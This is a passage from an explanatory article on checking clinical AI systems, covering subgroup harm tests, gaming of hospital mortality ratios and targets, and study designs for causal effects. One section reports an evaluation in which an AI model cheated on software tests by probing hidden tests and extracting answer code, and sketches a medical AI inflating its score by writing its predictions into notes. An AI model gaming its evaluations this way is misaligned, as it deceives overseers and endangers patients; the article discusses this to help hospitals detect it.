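| 7% | 1,030 | 2,200 |
| 8% | 480 | 1,060 |
| 10% | 190 | 430 |

The subgroup of 1,000 in the opening example would reach 480 patients in about six months, but many groups are far smaller. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a study of a score that warns of deterioration, covers 1.77 million hospital stays, of which 2,496 were by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. At that rate, the example hospital would have about 14 such patients a year and would need 34 years to reach 480.

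### Testing many groups without too many false alarms

If a hospital runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and the system has harmed nobody, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real subgroups overlap, which usually makes this chance somewhat lower.

The simplest remedy is prespecification, choosing a few groups before seeing any results. With three independent groups, the chance of a false alarm is 14%, and each test keeps its full power, so 480 patients still give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%. But the hospital will miss harm in any group it did not list.

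The hospital can test more groups if it divides the 5% significance threshold among them, as it can with repeated tests over time. With this Bonferroni correction, each of 20 tests has to reach 0.25%. A test on a group of 480 patients then has only a 50% chance of detecting the same harm, and the hospital needs about 880 patients in the group to restore that chance to 80%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can mean discarding a real difference. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports more than 20 subgroup comparisons for a model that predicts kidney injury, tested on one set of patients from a later period and another from elsewhere. Accuracy differed significantly for patients with sepsis, heart attacks or cirrhosis, but only the sepsis difference appeared in both sets, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.030. A Bonferroni correction for 22 tests requires a p-value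 below 0.0023, so neither sepsis result would have counted as significant.

A hospital that can investigate several alarms might prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of its alarms that are false. Methods that control this rate are less strict than the Bonferroni correction when several groups have been harmed, but they allow more false alarms.

Partial pooling takes a different approach, combining each group's death rate with the rate for all patients. The smaller the group, the more weight the overall rate gets. The weight on the group's own rate is:

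w = τ² ÷ (τ² + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the overall rate, n is the number of patients in the group, and τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups. Suppose p is 5% and τ is one percentage point. A group of 100 with ten deaths gets a weight of 17%, so its estimated rate is 5.9% instead of the observed 10%. A group of 1,000 with 80 deaths gets a weight of 68%, so its estimated rate is 7.0% instead of 8%.

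Pooling keeps a few unlucky deaths from making a small group look alarming, but it can also hide real harm. If the system had doubled the death rate in the group of 100, the pooled estimate would still average only 5.9%. Pooling a group with the same group at other hospitals is safer than pooling it with patients who may not share its problem.

Hospitals can also test for miscalibration in any subgroup, as Feng and colleagues do with their overconfidence check. To look for harm, an analyst can compare each patient's outcome with the risk of death predicted by a model fitted before the AI system arrived. A computer searches half of the patients for the group with the most deaths above expectation, and the analyst tests that finding on the other half. This method needs one final test instead of dozens and can reveal harm in a group nobody had thought of. But the search may pick the wrong group,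 and a group needs about 960 patients instead of 480 because only half of them count towards the test.

Feng and colleagues warn that a positive result may come from a very small group, or from a model that was poorly calibrated to begin with. The analyst can check for poor initial calibration by running the same comparison on patients from before the system was introduced. The test can also miss harm if it uses a poor outcome measure. For example, the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a test of whether its cost predictions matched actual costs in each racial group.

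Most hospitals should start by checking a few patient groups chosen in advance, because this gives the best chance of detecting harm that there is good reason to expect. A wider search can then suggest groups to test on the next year's patients.

### Groups too small for a mortality test

Analysts sometimes leave small groups out. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, a study of models that predict which children will be placed in care outside the home, compared only Black and White children because the other racial groups had fewer than 20 such placements in total. Comparing such small numbers would have shown little, but leaving these groups out leaves unknown whether the models work for them.

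Pooling data across hospitals is the best remedy. Ten hospitals that each treat 100 patients from a group every year would together reach 480 patients in about six months, while one hospital alone would need almost five years. Each hospital would still need to check its own results, because the pooled average could hide a harm confined to one hospital.

A hospital can also measure something more common than death, such as long waits for antibiotics. Suppose 30% of patients in a group normally wait more than three hours, and the figure rises to 45% after the hospital starts using the AI system. About 80 patients are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Longer waits give the hospital a reason to act before there are enough deaths to detect a change in the death rate, though they don't prove that more patients will die.

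When a subgroup has very few patients, clinicians can review every death in it, and the hospital can limit the system's use for that group until it knows more. The hospital should also publish the range of death rates that fits its data. Five deaths among 100 patients match an expected rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 11%.

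## Signs of gaming in the data

Gaming leaves a different pattern in the data from drift or honest error. The rewarded measure changes at about the time the reward begins, while related measures that carry no reward stay the same.

Suppose a health service announces in April that it will pay a bonus to hospitals that give sepsis patients antibiotics within an hour. From then on, one hospital's recorded times are much shorter, but its pharmacy log, which doesn't affect the bonus, shows drugs leaving the dispensary no sooner than before. That makes a real improvement unlikely. A change in the patients or a faulty clock could also alter the recorded times, but it would be a coincidence if either began in April and shortened them.

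| Cause | Scored measure | When the change starts | Related measures that carry no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Improves | When the reward begins | No change |
| Real improvement | Improves | When care changes | Usually improve too |
| Drift | Can go either way | When patients, records or practice change | Often change too |
| Honest error | Can go either way | At any time | Usually no change |

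This pattern does not prove dishonesty, because a hospital with a bad score has a reason to look for mistakes that worsen its score but little reason to look for mistakes that improve it. If it corrects only the first kind, each correction may be right and the score will still improve without any change in care. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes how Basildon and Thurrock, the trust with the worst mortality ratio in England in 2009, responded by recruiting more coders, who turn doctors' notes into diagnosis codes, instead of more doctors.

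### Recoding that raises expected deaths

A hospital with 60 deaths against 50 expected has a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) of 120. If it recodes its patients so that the model's prediction rises to 62 deaths, the SMR falls to 97, even though the number of actual deaths is still 60.

Some doctors openly recommend fuller coding. At a meeting of American palliative care specialists, Thomas Smith of Virginia Commonwealth University explained that listing every diagnosis improves a hospital's ratio even if its mortality stays the same, MDedge reported. The advice is legitimate if the patients really have those illnesses, but the improved ratio is then not evidence of better care.

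The code for palliative care, which relieves symptoms in patients whom doctors do not expect to cure, has a particularly large effect. In *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), a presentation by Telstra, which then ran England's HSMR, sepsis patients with the code were four times as likely to die as those without it. If the model therefore raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 40% when the code is added, each recoded patient adds 0.3 to the expected deaths. Forty such patients would raise the total from 50 to 62.

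### The palliative-care codes at three English trusts

In 2008, use of the palliative care code rose sharply at three trusts in the English West Midlands. By the third quarter, Mid Staffordshire was giving it to about 30% of patients, George Eliot to almost 40% and Walsall to 78%, as HSJ reported in 2011. These were probably shares of the patients who died, not of all patients. Across England, hospitals gave the code to 7.8% of patients who died in 2008–09, according to Straight Statistics.

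Brian Jarman, who led the development of the HSMR, told the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire that only a sudden conversion into terminal care hospitals could explain such a rise. He called the rise a "concerted effort" in the region. His best evidence was the timing. National guidance widened the definition of palliative care in March 2007, and Medway, another trust that used the code heavily, began using it more straight away, apparently through carelessness. The three West Midlands trusts increased their use about a year later, shortly after the regulator announced an investigation of Mid Staffordshire.

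The trusts gave different explanations:

- George Eliot denied any link with the investigation and said its increase matched the national trend. Jarman replied that his figures concerned patients who died, and that among them the increase was very sharp.
- Walsall had reviewed its coding after a poor published ratio in 2007 and concluded that it was using the code too little. It told its coders to correct this, but they misread the instruction and used the code where it did not belong.
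- Mid Staffordshire accepted that its coding had changed, but said that better end-of-life care had made it clearer which patients should have the code, and that the fall in unexpected deaths was real.

Jarman did not pursue his allegations against the other two trusts after they replied. The inquiry found no proof of dishonest manipulation at any of the three, but concluded that gaming was possible and that hospital data needed regular independent audits. If Walsall's account is right, its bad score prompted the change and an honest mistake then exaggerated it, which a statistical test could not have distinguished from cheating.

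The effect on the ratios could still be large. Walsall's HSMR fell by more than 30% in three years, and its medical director told Straight Statistics that palliative coding accounted for about a third of the recent improvement.

Mid Staffordshire's expected deaths rose by 50 between 2007 and 2009 while its observed deaths fell by 130. Recoding can explain the rise in expected deaths but probably little of the fall in observed ones. (The trust had also stopped recording people who were dead on arrival as admissions, which would have removed some deaths from the count.)

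The SHMI can serve as a check because it does not adjust for the palliative code and it includes deaths after discharge. Jacques and colleagues found that Mid Staffordshire's SHMI fell by an average of 4.4 points a quarter between 2005 and 2010, compared with about 1.2 points for England. Mid Staffordshire was the only trust whose rate of improvement lay outside the 99.9% limits. The palliative code cannot have caused that fall, but other coding changes may have contributed, since the SHMI depends on each patient's main diagnosis and other recorded illnesses.

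Analysts can test any suspect input by recalculating the ratio without it. When Jacques and colleagues removed patients' other illnesses from the national model, the fall in the SHMI shrank from 24% to 18%. Fuller recording of those illnesses may therefore explain about a quarter of England's apparent improvement, though some of the increase in recorded illness may have been real.

### An implausible death rate after hip fracture

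Mid Staffordshire's results for broken hips raised a separate suspicion. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, noticed that the trust's mortality ratio for these patients was 19.87 in a 2009 hospital guide, against a national average of 100. Every other hospital in the guide's top 30 had a ratio more than twice as high. The trust attributed its figure to better coding.

Moving a few deaths to another diagnosis can sharply lower a group's mortality ratio, which is observed deaths as a percentage of expected deaths. Suppose 100 patients have broken hips, each with a 10% risk of death, and ten die. Eight of the ten caught pneumonia in hospital, and the coders record pneumonia as their main diagnosis. The hip-fracture group now has 92 patients, 9.2 expected deaths and two observed deaths, so its ratio falls from 100 to 22.

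The trust's coding manager defended the practice, saying that national guidance was to code the main condition treated during the stay, which could be a long bout of pneumonia instead of the fracture that brought the patient in. But in 2008 she had also begun coding every death herself, out of respect for the patients. Jarman conceded that changing the coding only for patients who had died could distort the ratios more than changing it for everyone.

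Analysts can compare how often the main diagnosis changed for patients who died and for similar patients who survived. If coders changed it to pneumonia for eight of a group's ten deaths but only three of its 30 survivors with pneumonia, they removed deaths from the group selectively. Those eight deaths should reappear in the pneumonia group, so an analyst can find them by counting deaths across all diagnoses.

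### The same code in Canada

Canada's version of the HSMR leaves out patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care. Excluding a patient who dies lowers the observed death count by one, but lowers the expected count only by that patient's predicted risk of death. If a hospital with 60 deaths against 50 expected reclassifies 15 dying patients as palliative, each with a 30% predicted risk, it has 45 deaths against 45.5 expected, and its ratio falls from 120 to 99.

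*Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, by Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox, covers 12.6 million hospital discharges from before and after November 2007, when the national health statistics agency first published hospitals' standardised mortality ratios (HSMRs). The national HSMR fell by 8.55 points between 2004–06 and 2008–10, while the number of palliative cases rose sharply compared with the number expected. When the researchers recalculated the HSMR in several ways with palliative patients included, the largest fall was 6.35 points, and one method gave a rise of 2.30. They estimate that palliative coding contributed at least a quarter of the original fall.

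The agency had issued new coding guidelines in 2006, a year before the ratios were published, so the rise in palliative coding could be a response to either. Comparing hospitals with and without published results helps separate the two effects.

| Share of patients with any palliative code | 2004–06 | 2008–10 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with published ratios | 1.67% | 3.40% | 1.73 points |
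| Other hospitals | 1.78% | 3.18% | 1.40 points |

If the change at the other hospitals shows what the guidelines and other general changes would have done anyway, publication accounts for only 0.33 points, about a fifth of the rise at the hospitals with published ratios. The true figure could be higher, because other hospitals may have followed the example of the large ones. Chong and colleagues also had to infer from patient numbers which hospitals had published results. Still, these figures suggest that most of the increase had causes other than public pressure.

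Some hospitals' ratios depended heavily on the palliative code. One Winnipeg hospital had an HSMR of 118 with palliative patients included and 55 without. *Do hospital standardized mortality ratios measure patient safety?* (2008), a study of the city's hospitals, concludes that differences in palliative coding and in where patients die limit comparisons between hospitals.

### Why the SHMI ignores palliative care

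The SHMI does not adjust for palliative care, which trusts record inconsistently. *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* instead gives the share of each trust's patients and deaths with a palliative care record. Readers can see whether a trust treats unusually many dying patients, but the trust cannot improve its mortality ratio by coding more patients as palliative.

Removing the palliative care code protects against gaming, but Telstra found that it also made every one of the HSMR's models worse at predicting deaths. Telstra argued that hospitals with many palliative patients would then look worse than they should. Keeping the code was also unfair, because trusts with their own palliative care team were more likely to record it.

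As a compromise, Telstra considered counting the code only if it appeared in the first part of the stay. That would have reduced the share of patients with the code from 2.8% to 1.5% in 2021–22, because nearly half of them got it later, when staff could often see that the patient was dying. Codes from the day of arrival are harder to manipulate, which is another reason for a hospital to prefer them when it adjusts for illness in checking an AI system.

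### Bunching at a threshold

A target with a sharp cut-off gives staff a reason to move results across it. In 2004, England set a target that 98% of emergency patients should leave the department for home or a ward within four hours. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, long waits fell significantly at first. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports criticism that the target led to "gaming" and "cheating".

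Without a target, the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval should change smoothly. Suppose a smooth curve predicts that 100 patients leave between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours, and 95 in the next ten minutes. If the department records 190 and 20 instead, chance cannot explain the difference, because counts of this size usually vary by only about ten.

A spike may mean that staff recorded false times, or that they hurried patients out before the deadline. The department can compare its records with a time that isn't subject to a target, such as that of the patient's first observation on a ward. If patients really did leave sooner, the department should check whether more of them returned within a week or died, because it may have met its target while treating them badly.

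*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* uses the shape of the distribution in this way, and also checks the last digit of each recorded time. The target was six hours, or 360 minutes. Of patients with a recorded stay between 360 and 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a time ending in zero. In a group of 200, that is 20 patients, give or take about four. If 60 of them are recorded at exactly 360 minutes, staff have probably rounded some longer stays down to the target.

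Busy staff also round times for innocent reasons, but they would do so at five and seven hours as well as at six, and would have done so before the target existed. The New Zealand researchers had records from 2007 to 2012, including two years before the target began, so they could compare rounding before and after it.

An AI system's reported accuracy can also stay suspiciously close to a target. A contract might penalise a developer if its sepsis system's sensitivity falls below 85% in any quarter. With 125 sepsis patients a quarter, chance alone would typically move sensitivity by about three percentage points. If the developer reports between 85% and 86% for eight quarters in a row, the results are too steady to believe, and the hospital should ask how the developer chose which cases to count.

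### Deaths just after day 30

A common quality measure in the United States counts deaths within 30 days of an operation, which gives hospitals a reason to keep surgical patients alive until day 31. A hospital could improve its result by postponing palliative care or by continuing life support it would otherwise have withdrawn. Deaths would then dip just before day 30 and rise just after it.

Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked for a jump in deaths after day 30 in 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared death rates on days 26–30 with those on days 31–35 at each hospital and found no significant increase at any of them. The combined survival curve for all the hospitals also showed no visible drop after day 30. They concluded that the result supports the integrity of the 30-day measure.

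The result for individual hospitals is much less reassuring than it looks. Because the researchers ran 158 tests, they used a Bonferroni correction and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was 0.00029 or less. Their description suggests that each test compared five daily death rates with five others by rank. Ten values can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value, reached when all five later rates are higher than all five earlier ones, would be 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008. If that is how they ran the test, no hospital could have reached the threshold, however sharply its death rate rose on day 31.

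A test that counted patients instead of days would also have missed most gaming at a single hospital. For example, a hospital might have 200 surgical patients still in its beds, of whom ten would normally die in five days. If 20 died in the five days after day 30, the test would detect the doubling only about one time in 25 at the corrected threshold.

The data also covered only deaths in the hospital. If doctors kept a patient alive until day 31 and then sent them to a hospice, the death would not have been counted, so the data would not have shown the jump even if the practice had been common. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that they selected mostly large urban hospitals. The incentive may also have been weak in those years, since in 2019 they still described payment based on the measure as a future possibility.

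The combined survival curve is better evidence, because any widespread gaming should have shown up in it, at least among patients who died in hospital. A stronger study would link the records to death registrations and run one test, chosen in advance, on all the hospitals together. Each of the 158 hospitals had at least 100 patients who stayed 30 days or more, which makes at least 15,800 in total. If 5% of such patients normally die in five days, the test would almost certainly detect a rise to 6%. The study could then compare hospitals that lose money for a poor score with those that do not.

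### Accuracy on the cases that remain

Cases can also disappear from a score. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that heart surgeons in New York turned away high-risk patients after the state published death rates for individual surgeons. Those patients did not count in the surgeons' figures, whether or not they survived.

An AI system can do something similar by declining to judge difficult cases. Here are the results of an imaginary system that reads 10,000 scans:

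| Scans | Number | With cancer | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Difficult | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 385 | 77% |

The developer can report a sensitivity of 95% instead of 77% by setting the system to decline the 2,000 difficult scans, even though the system reads no scan better than before.

Whether patients benefit depends on how well radiologists read the declined scans. If radiologists find 140 of the 200 cancers in those scans, the hospital finds 425 cancers in total, 40 more than the system found on its own. If the radiologists are overworked and find only 80, the total falls to 365, but the reported sensitivity is still 95%.

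A system that passes difficult cases to a person can therefore be a good design, but the developer should report how many cases it declines and how common the disease is among them. Here, 10% of the declined scans show cancer, compared with 3.75% of the others. The hospital can also calculate the share of all cancers that the system itself found, which is 285 out of 500, or 57%. The developer cannot raise this share by choosing which scans the system declines.

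Timing helps distinguish gaming from ordinary caution. If the system has always declined to read 20% of scans and the share rises to 35% in the month a 90% sensitivity target takes effect, while image quality stays the same, the hospital should ask why. The hospital should follow every patient scanned, including those whose scans the system declined to read.

### Blinded audits and undisclosed measures

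A hospital can test a reported score most directly by repeating the measurement in a way that the people who produced the score cannot influence. In a blinded audit, for example, clinicians assess a random sample of patients without knowing the system's output or the recorded diagnosis.

The example hospital's sepsis system has a reported sensitivity of 80%, based on 400 cases caught and 100 recorded misses among the 8,650 patients without an alert. An auditor randomly picks one in ten of those patients, 865 in all, and mixes their records with some from patients with alerts. Reviewers find that 20 of the 865 had sepsis, which implies about 200 misses in total. If the 400 caught cases were all really sepsis, the sensitivity is 400 out of 600, or 67%. This estimate rests on only 20 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%, all below the reported 80%.

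Poor record-keeping could produce a 13-point gap between reported and audited sensitivity as easily as gaming could. To help tell them apart, the hospital should also audit a sample from before the developer's payment depended on sensitivity. If the reported figure was already 13 points too high, the labels were probably poor from the start. Gaming becomes much more likely if the gap appeared only after that payment arrangement began.

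Independent inspections have contradicted reassuring figures before. Hawkes reported that the guide that gave Mid Staffordshire its implausible hip-fracture ratio also rated it the ninth safest hospital in England, while the regulator called it "appalling". A comment under Jarman's name on the Straight Statistics article quotes a 2008 American report on England's system of self-assessment. According to that report, inspectors who visited hospitals thought to be at risk disagreed with the hospitals' own assessments two-thirds of the time. The share would presumably be lower for hospitals in general, since these were chosen because of the suspected risk.

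Audits take a lot of clinicians' time. Tracking a few outcome measures without disclosing them takes less. If a hospital rewards shorter times to antibiotics, for example, it can also track deaths within 45 days and the share of patients who need intensive care. A real improvement should eventually affect some of these, while a change in how staff record times will not. But the hospital has to choose measures that better care would change, and it needs enough patients to detect the change. It will also need to replace the measures now and then, because staff and developers tend to find out which ones it tracks.

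Testing a system on undisclosed cases can reveal whether its developer's accuracy figures are inflated. If the system scores 95% on cases the developer has seen but 80% on new cases from the same wards and months, the developer has probably fitted it to the known cases, perhaps unintentionally.

### Systems that learn to exploit a score

A trained system can raise its score in ways its developer never intended. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did this to a limited extent, by using antibiotic orders to predict sepsis that doctors already suspected. Its formula was fixed, so it could not develop new shortcuts after hospitals installed it.

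More capable AI systems can look for ways to game a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

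The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

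The experiment concerned software. Most medical AI systems cannot influence their own evaluation, but one that both predicts diagnoses and drafts clinical notes could. If its developer trains it to match the recorded diagnosis, and coders take that diagnosis from the notes, the system can raise its score by writing its own prediction into them. Its accuracy would then look much better against diagnoses from the notes than against laboratory results or a blinded review. The hospital could check for that gap whenever the developer updates the system.

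A fall in detected exploits would not be enough to reassure the hospital. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. METR's own access was also limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

A hospital can still copy METR's practice of calculating the score more than one way. In the earlier example, 300 of the sepsis system's 400 true alerts came after treatment had begun. Whether those 300 alerts deserve credit is just as open to dispute, even though they are not cheating.

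| How evaluators count the disputed results | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Sepsis system's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 20% (100 of 500) |
| Left out | 71 hours | 50% (100 of 200) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | 80% (400 of 500) |

The hospital can leave the dispute unresolved if the three figures for a system are close together, but if they are as far apart as these, it should read the disputed cases before relying on any of the figures.

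## Testing whether the system caused the change

If deaths fall after a hospital switches on an AI system, and an audit finds no sign of gaming, the hospital still does not know whether the system saved anyone. It would need to know how many patients would have died in the same months without the system. It can only estimate that number from other patients, such as its own earlier patients, patients at another hospital, or patients randomly assigned to go without alerts. The estimate is more convincing when these patients closely resemble the ones whose care involved the system.

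### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest design compares death rates before and after launch. This works only if nothing else that affects those rates changed, which is rarely true in a hospital. Illness varies from winter to winter, coding rules change, and a hospital that installs a sepsis alert usually trains its staff in sepsis care at the same time.

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) used this design at a British hospital. The system, which was not AI, sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team, the staff who attend patients whose condition suddenly worsens. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, but a milder season or a change in admissions could also produce it. Orders not to attempt resuscitation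 rose from 99 to 135, so either the system affected doctors' decisions about dying patients or something else was changing on those wards.

An alert can also change which patients the hospital counts. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that deaths among patients with acute kidney injury fell at a South American teaching hospital after it introduced an alert and a standard set of treatments. More of the later patients stayed at the mildest stage, which the researchers say may have contributed to the fall. The new care may have kept those patients from getting worse, or staff may have started noticing milder cases. Deaths fell at every stage, so a milder mix of patients is probably not the whole explanation.

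### Interrupted time series

A hospital with several years of monthly data can allow for a trend that began before the launch. An interrupted time series fits a line to the monthly death rate:

rate = a + b × month + c × (1 after launch, otherwise 0) + d × months since launch

Here b is the earlier trend, c is any sudden change at launch and d is any change in the slope. Suppose sepsis mortality fell steadily from 22% to 20% in the two years before launch, then to 19% in the year after. Average mortality was 21% before launch and 19.5% after, so a before-and-after comparison would make the system appear to have cut mortality by 1.5 percentage points. But mortality kept falling at the same rate, so the time series gives zero for both c and d. A study of a rapid-response system in 292 Australian hospitals, cited by Escobar and colleagues at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, found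 a similar pattern. Mortality had already been improving and continued to do so, with additional improvement only among low-risk patients.

The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. It fails when something else changes at the launch date, and it is unreliable when the period after launch is short.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates COMPOSER, a model that warns nurses of sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. The study covers 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 11.4% of the later patients would have died in hospital without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The actual figure was 9.5%, a difference they translate into 22 lives saved.

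Before launch, however, the death rate was 10.3%, so it actually fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the reported reduction come from the model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. At the earlier rate, about 119 of the later patients would have died, and 109 did. Chance alone often shifts such a count by ten. The estimate may be right, since the alerts ran from December to April and winter can bring more deaths. But the later patients looked no sicker than the earlier ones on the study's main measures of illness.

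Other results make a benefit plausible. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded to an alert by promising to tell a doctor immediately, though nurses probably did this most often for the patients who looked sickest. But mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The researchers had no department without COMPOSER to compare with during the same months, and they accept that the study cannot establish cause.

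### Difference-in-differences

A comparison hospital can provide what the San Diego study lacked. Suppose the example hospital and a neighbouring hospital each treat 500 sepsis patients a year, and only the example hospital introduces the AI system.

| | Death rate before | Death rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the system | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Hospital without it | 21% | 19% | −2 points |
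| Difference between the changes | | | −1 point |

The neighbour's fall of two points estimates what would have happened without the system, so the system's estimated effect is the remaining one point, or five lives a year. This estimate assumes parallel trends, which means that without the system both hospitals' death rates would have changed by the same amount. The rates themselves can differ. Analysts can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the system.

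The assumption fails when a hospital adopts the system for a reason related to its mortality. A hospital that buys an alert after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. One that has just appointed an energetic head of sepsis care may buy the alert and improve for other reasons.

The result can also depend on the scale used to compare the changes. If the death rate fell from 20% to 17% at the hospital with the system and from 10% to 8.5% at its neighbour, the first hospital's rate would have fallen by 1.5 percentage points more, and an analyst who compared percentage points would report a benefit. But both rates would have fallen by 15%, so an analyst who compared ratios would report none.

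Chance is a bigger problem, because it affects all four death rates. Each rate is based on 500 patients, so the one-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about eight points of benefit to six points of harm. Each of the four groups would need about 49,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point.

### Staggered introduction across hospitals

A group of hospitals can introduce a system at one site after another, so that each site serves as a comparison until it gets the system. Any general improvement in care also appears at the sites still waiting, so analysts can subtract it. The design assumes that the order of introduction is unrelated to which hospitals were about to improve. Choosing the order at random makes this true on average, but with only a few hospitals, the ones about to improve could still fall mostly early or late in the order by chance.

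Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor this way at 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and early 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar 2020) reports the results. A regression model scored ward patients every hour and flagged those with at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. The model had an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of only 49%. Remote nurses reviewed each flagged record and, if necessary, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor.

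Of 548,838 hospital stays, 43,949 reached the alert threshold. The comparison patients reached it at hospitals that did not yet have the programme, so no alert was sent.

| | Programme running | Programme not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, patients at hospitals with the programme were 16% less likely to die (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar converts this into 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 stays, or 520 a year. However, the study covered 153,000 stays a year, so 3.0 per 1,000 comes to about 460.

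The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals. If care in general had improved, the rate might also have fallen among patients who never reached the alert threshold, but it did not fall significantly in that group (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). Those patients did have 6% fewer admissions to intensive care, however, which suggests that something besides the alerts was changing.

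The order in which hospitals adopted the programme is a weakness, because Kaiser randomised it for only three hospitals and chose it for the other 16 on operational and geographic grounds. Escobar also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study did, some deaths among patients with alerts in the last month were missed, which would favour the programme because every hospital had it by then. At most about 1,000 of the 15,487 patients could be affected, so the missed deaths would explain only a small part of the result.

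A more serious problem is that the programme included much more than an algorithm. Hospitals also got rapid-response nurses who were on duty at all hours and had no other patients to look after. The researchers looked for changes in monitoring and treatment that could explain the lower mortality and found no consistent ones, so Escobar cannot rule out that a broad change in hospital culture saved the patients. The study is good evidence for the whole programme, but a hospital that bought only the model could not expect the same result.

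### Patients whose doctors confirmed the alert

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, at five hospitals. They compared 6,877 patients with sepsis according to whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, patients whose alert was confirmed in that time had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms.

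TREWS monitored all of these patients, so the study compares those whose alerts got a fast response with those whose alerts got a slow one. It therefore depends on conditional exchangeability, the assumption that no unrecorded difference between the groups affected survival. If doctors confirm more alerts on quiet shifts, when patients also get better care, patients with confirmed alerts could survive more often even if the alerts do nothing.

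| | Confirmed: patients (deaths) | Not confirmed: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts, 15% die | 800 (120) | 200 (30) |
| Busy shifts, 20% die | 400 (80) | 600 (120) |
| All | 1,200 (200, or 16.7%) | 800 (150, or 18.8%) |

Patients with confirmed alerts die less often by two percentage points, even though the alert saved nobody. The bias could also make a real benefit look smaller than it is, if doctors confirm alerts fastest for the sickest patients. According to the review, the TREWS result matters to clinicians, but unmeasured differences remain possible because nobody randomised the responses.

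Later accounts do not always make this clear. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, calls the TREWS study a "prospective multisite trial", which many readers will take to mean a randomised trial.

### Random withholding of alerts

In a randomised trial, the system scores every patient and, when a score crosses the threshold, randomly shows or withholds the alert. It records the withheld alerts, so researchers can identify the patients in both groups whose scores crossed the threshold. These groups differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. The design uses only genuine predictions, unlike the test for performativity that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose.

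The main assumption is that patients without alerts get the care they would have had if the system did not exist. This fails if doctors learn from the alerts and apply what they learn to patients without them. If alerts save four in every 100 patients who have them, but this learning saves two in every 100 of those who don't, the trial shows a benefit of only two in every 100. The assumption can also fail if staff rush to patients with alerts and neglect those without, which makes the system look better than it is. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces both problems but requires many more patients.

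In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors to an alert group or a control group. An AI system used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients had a high risk of death. It sent doctors warnings only about those in the alert group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review.

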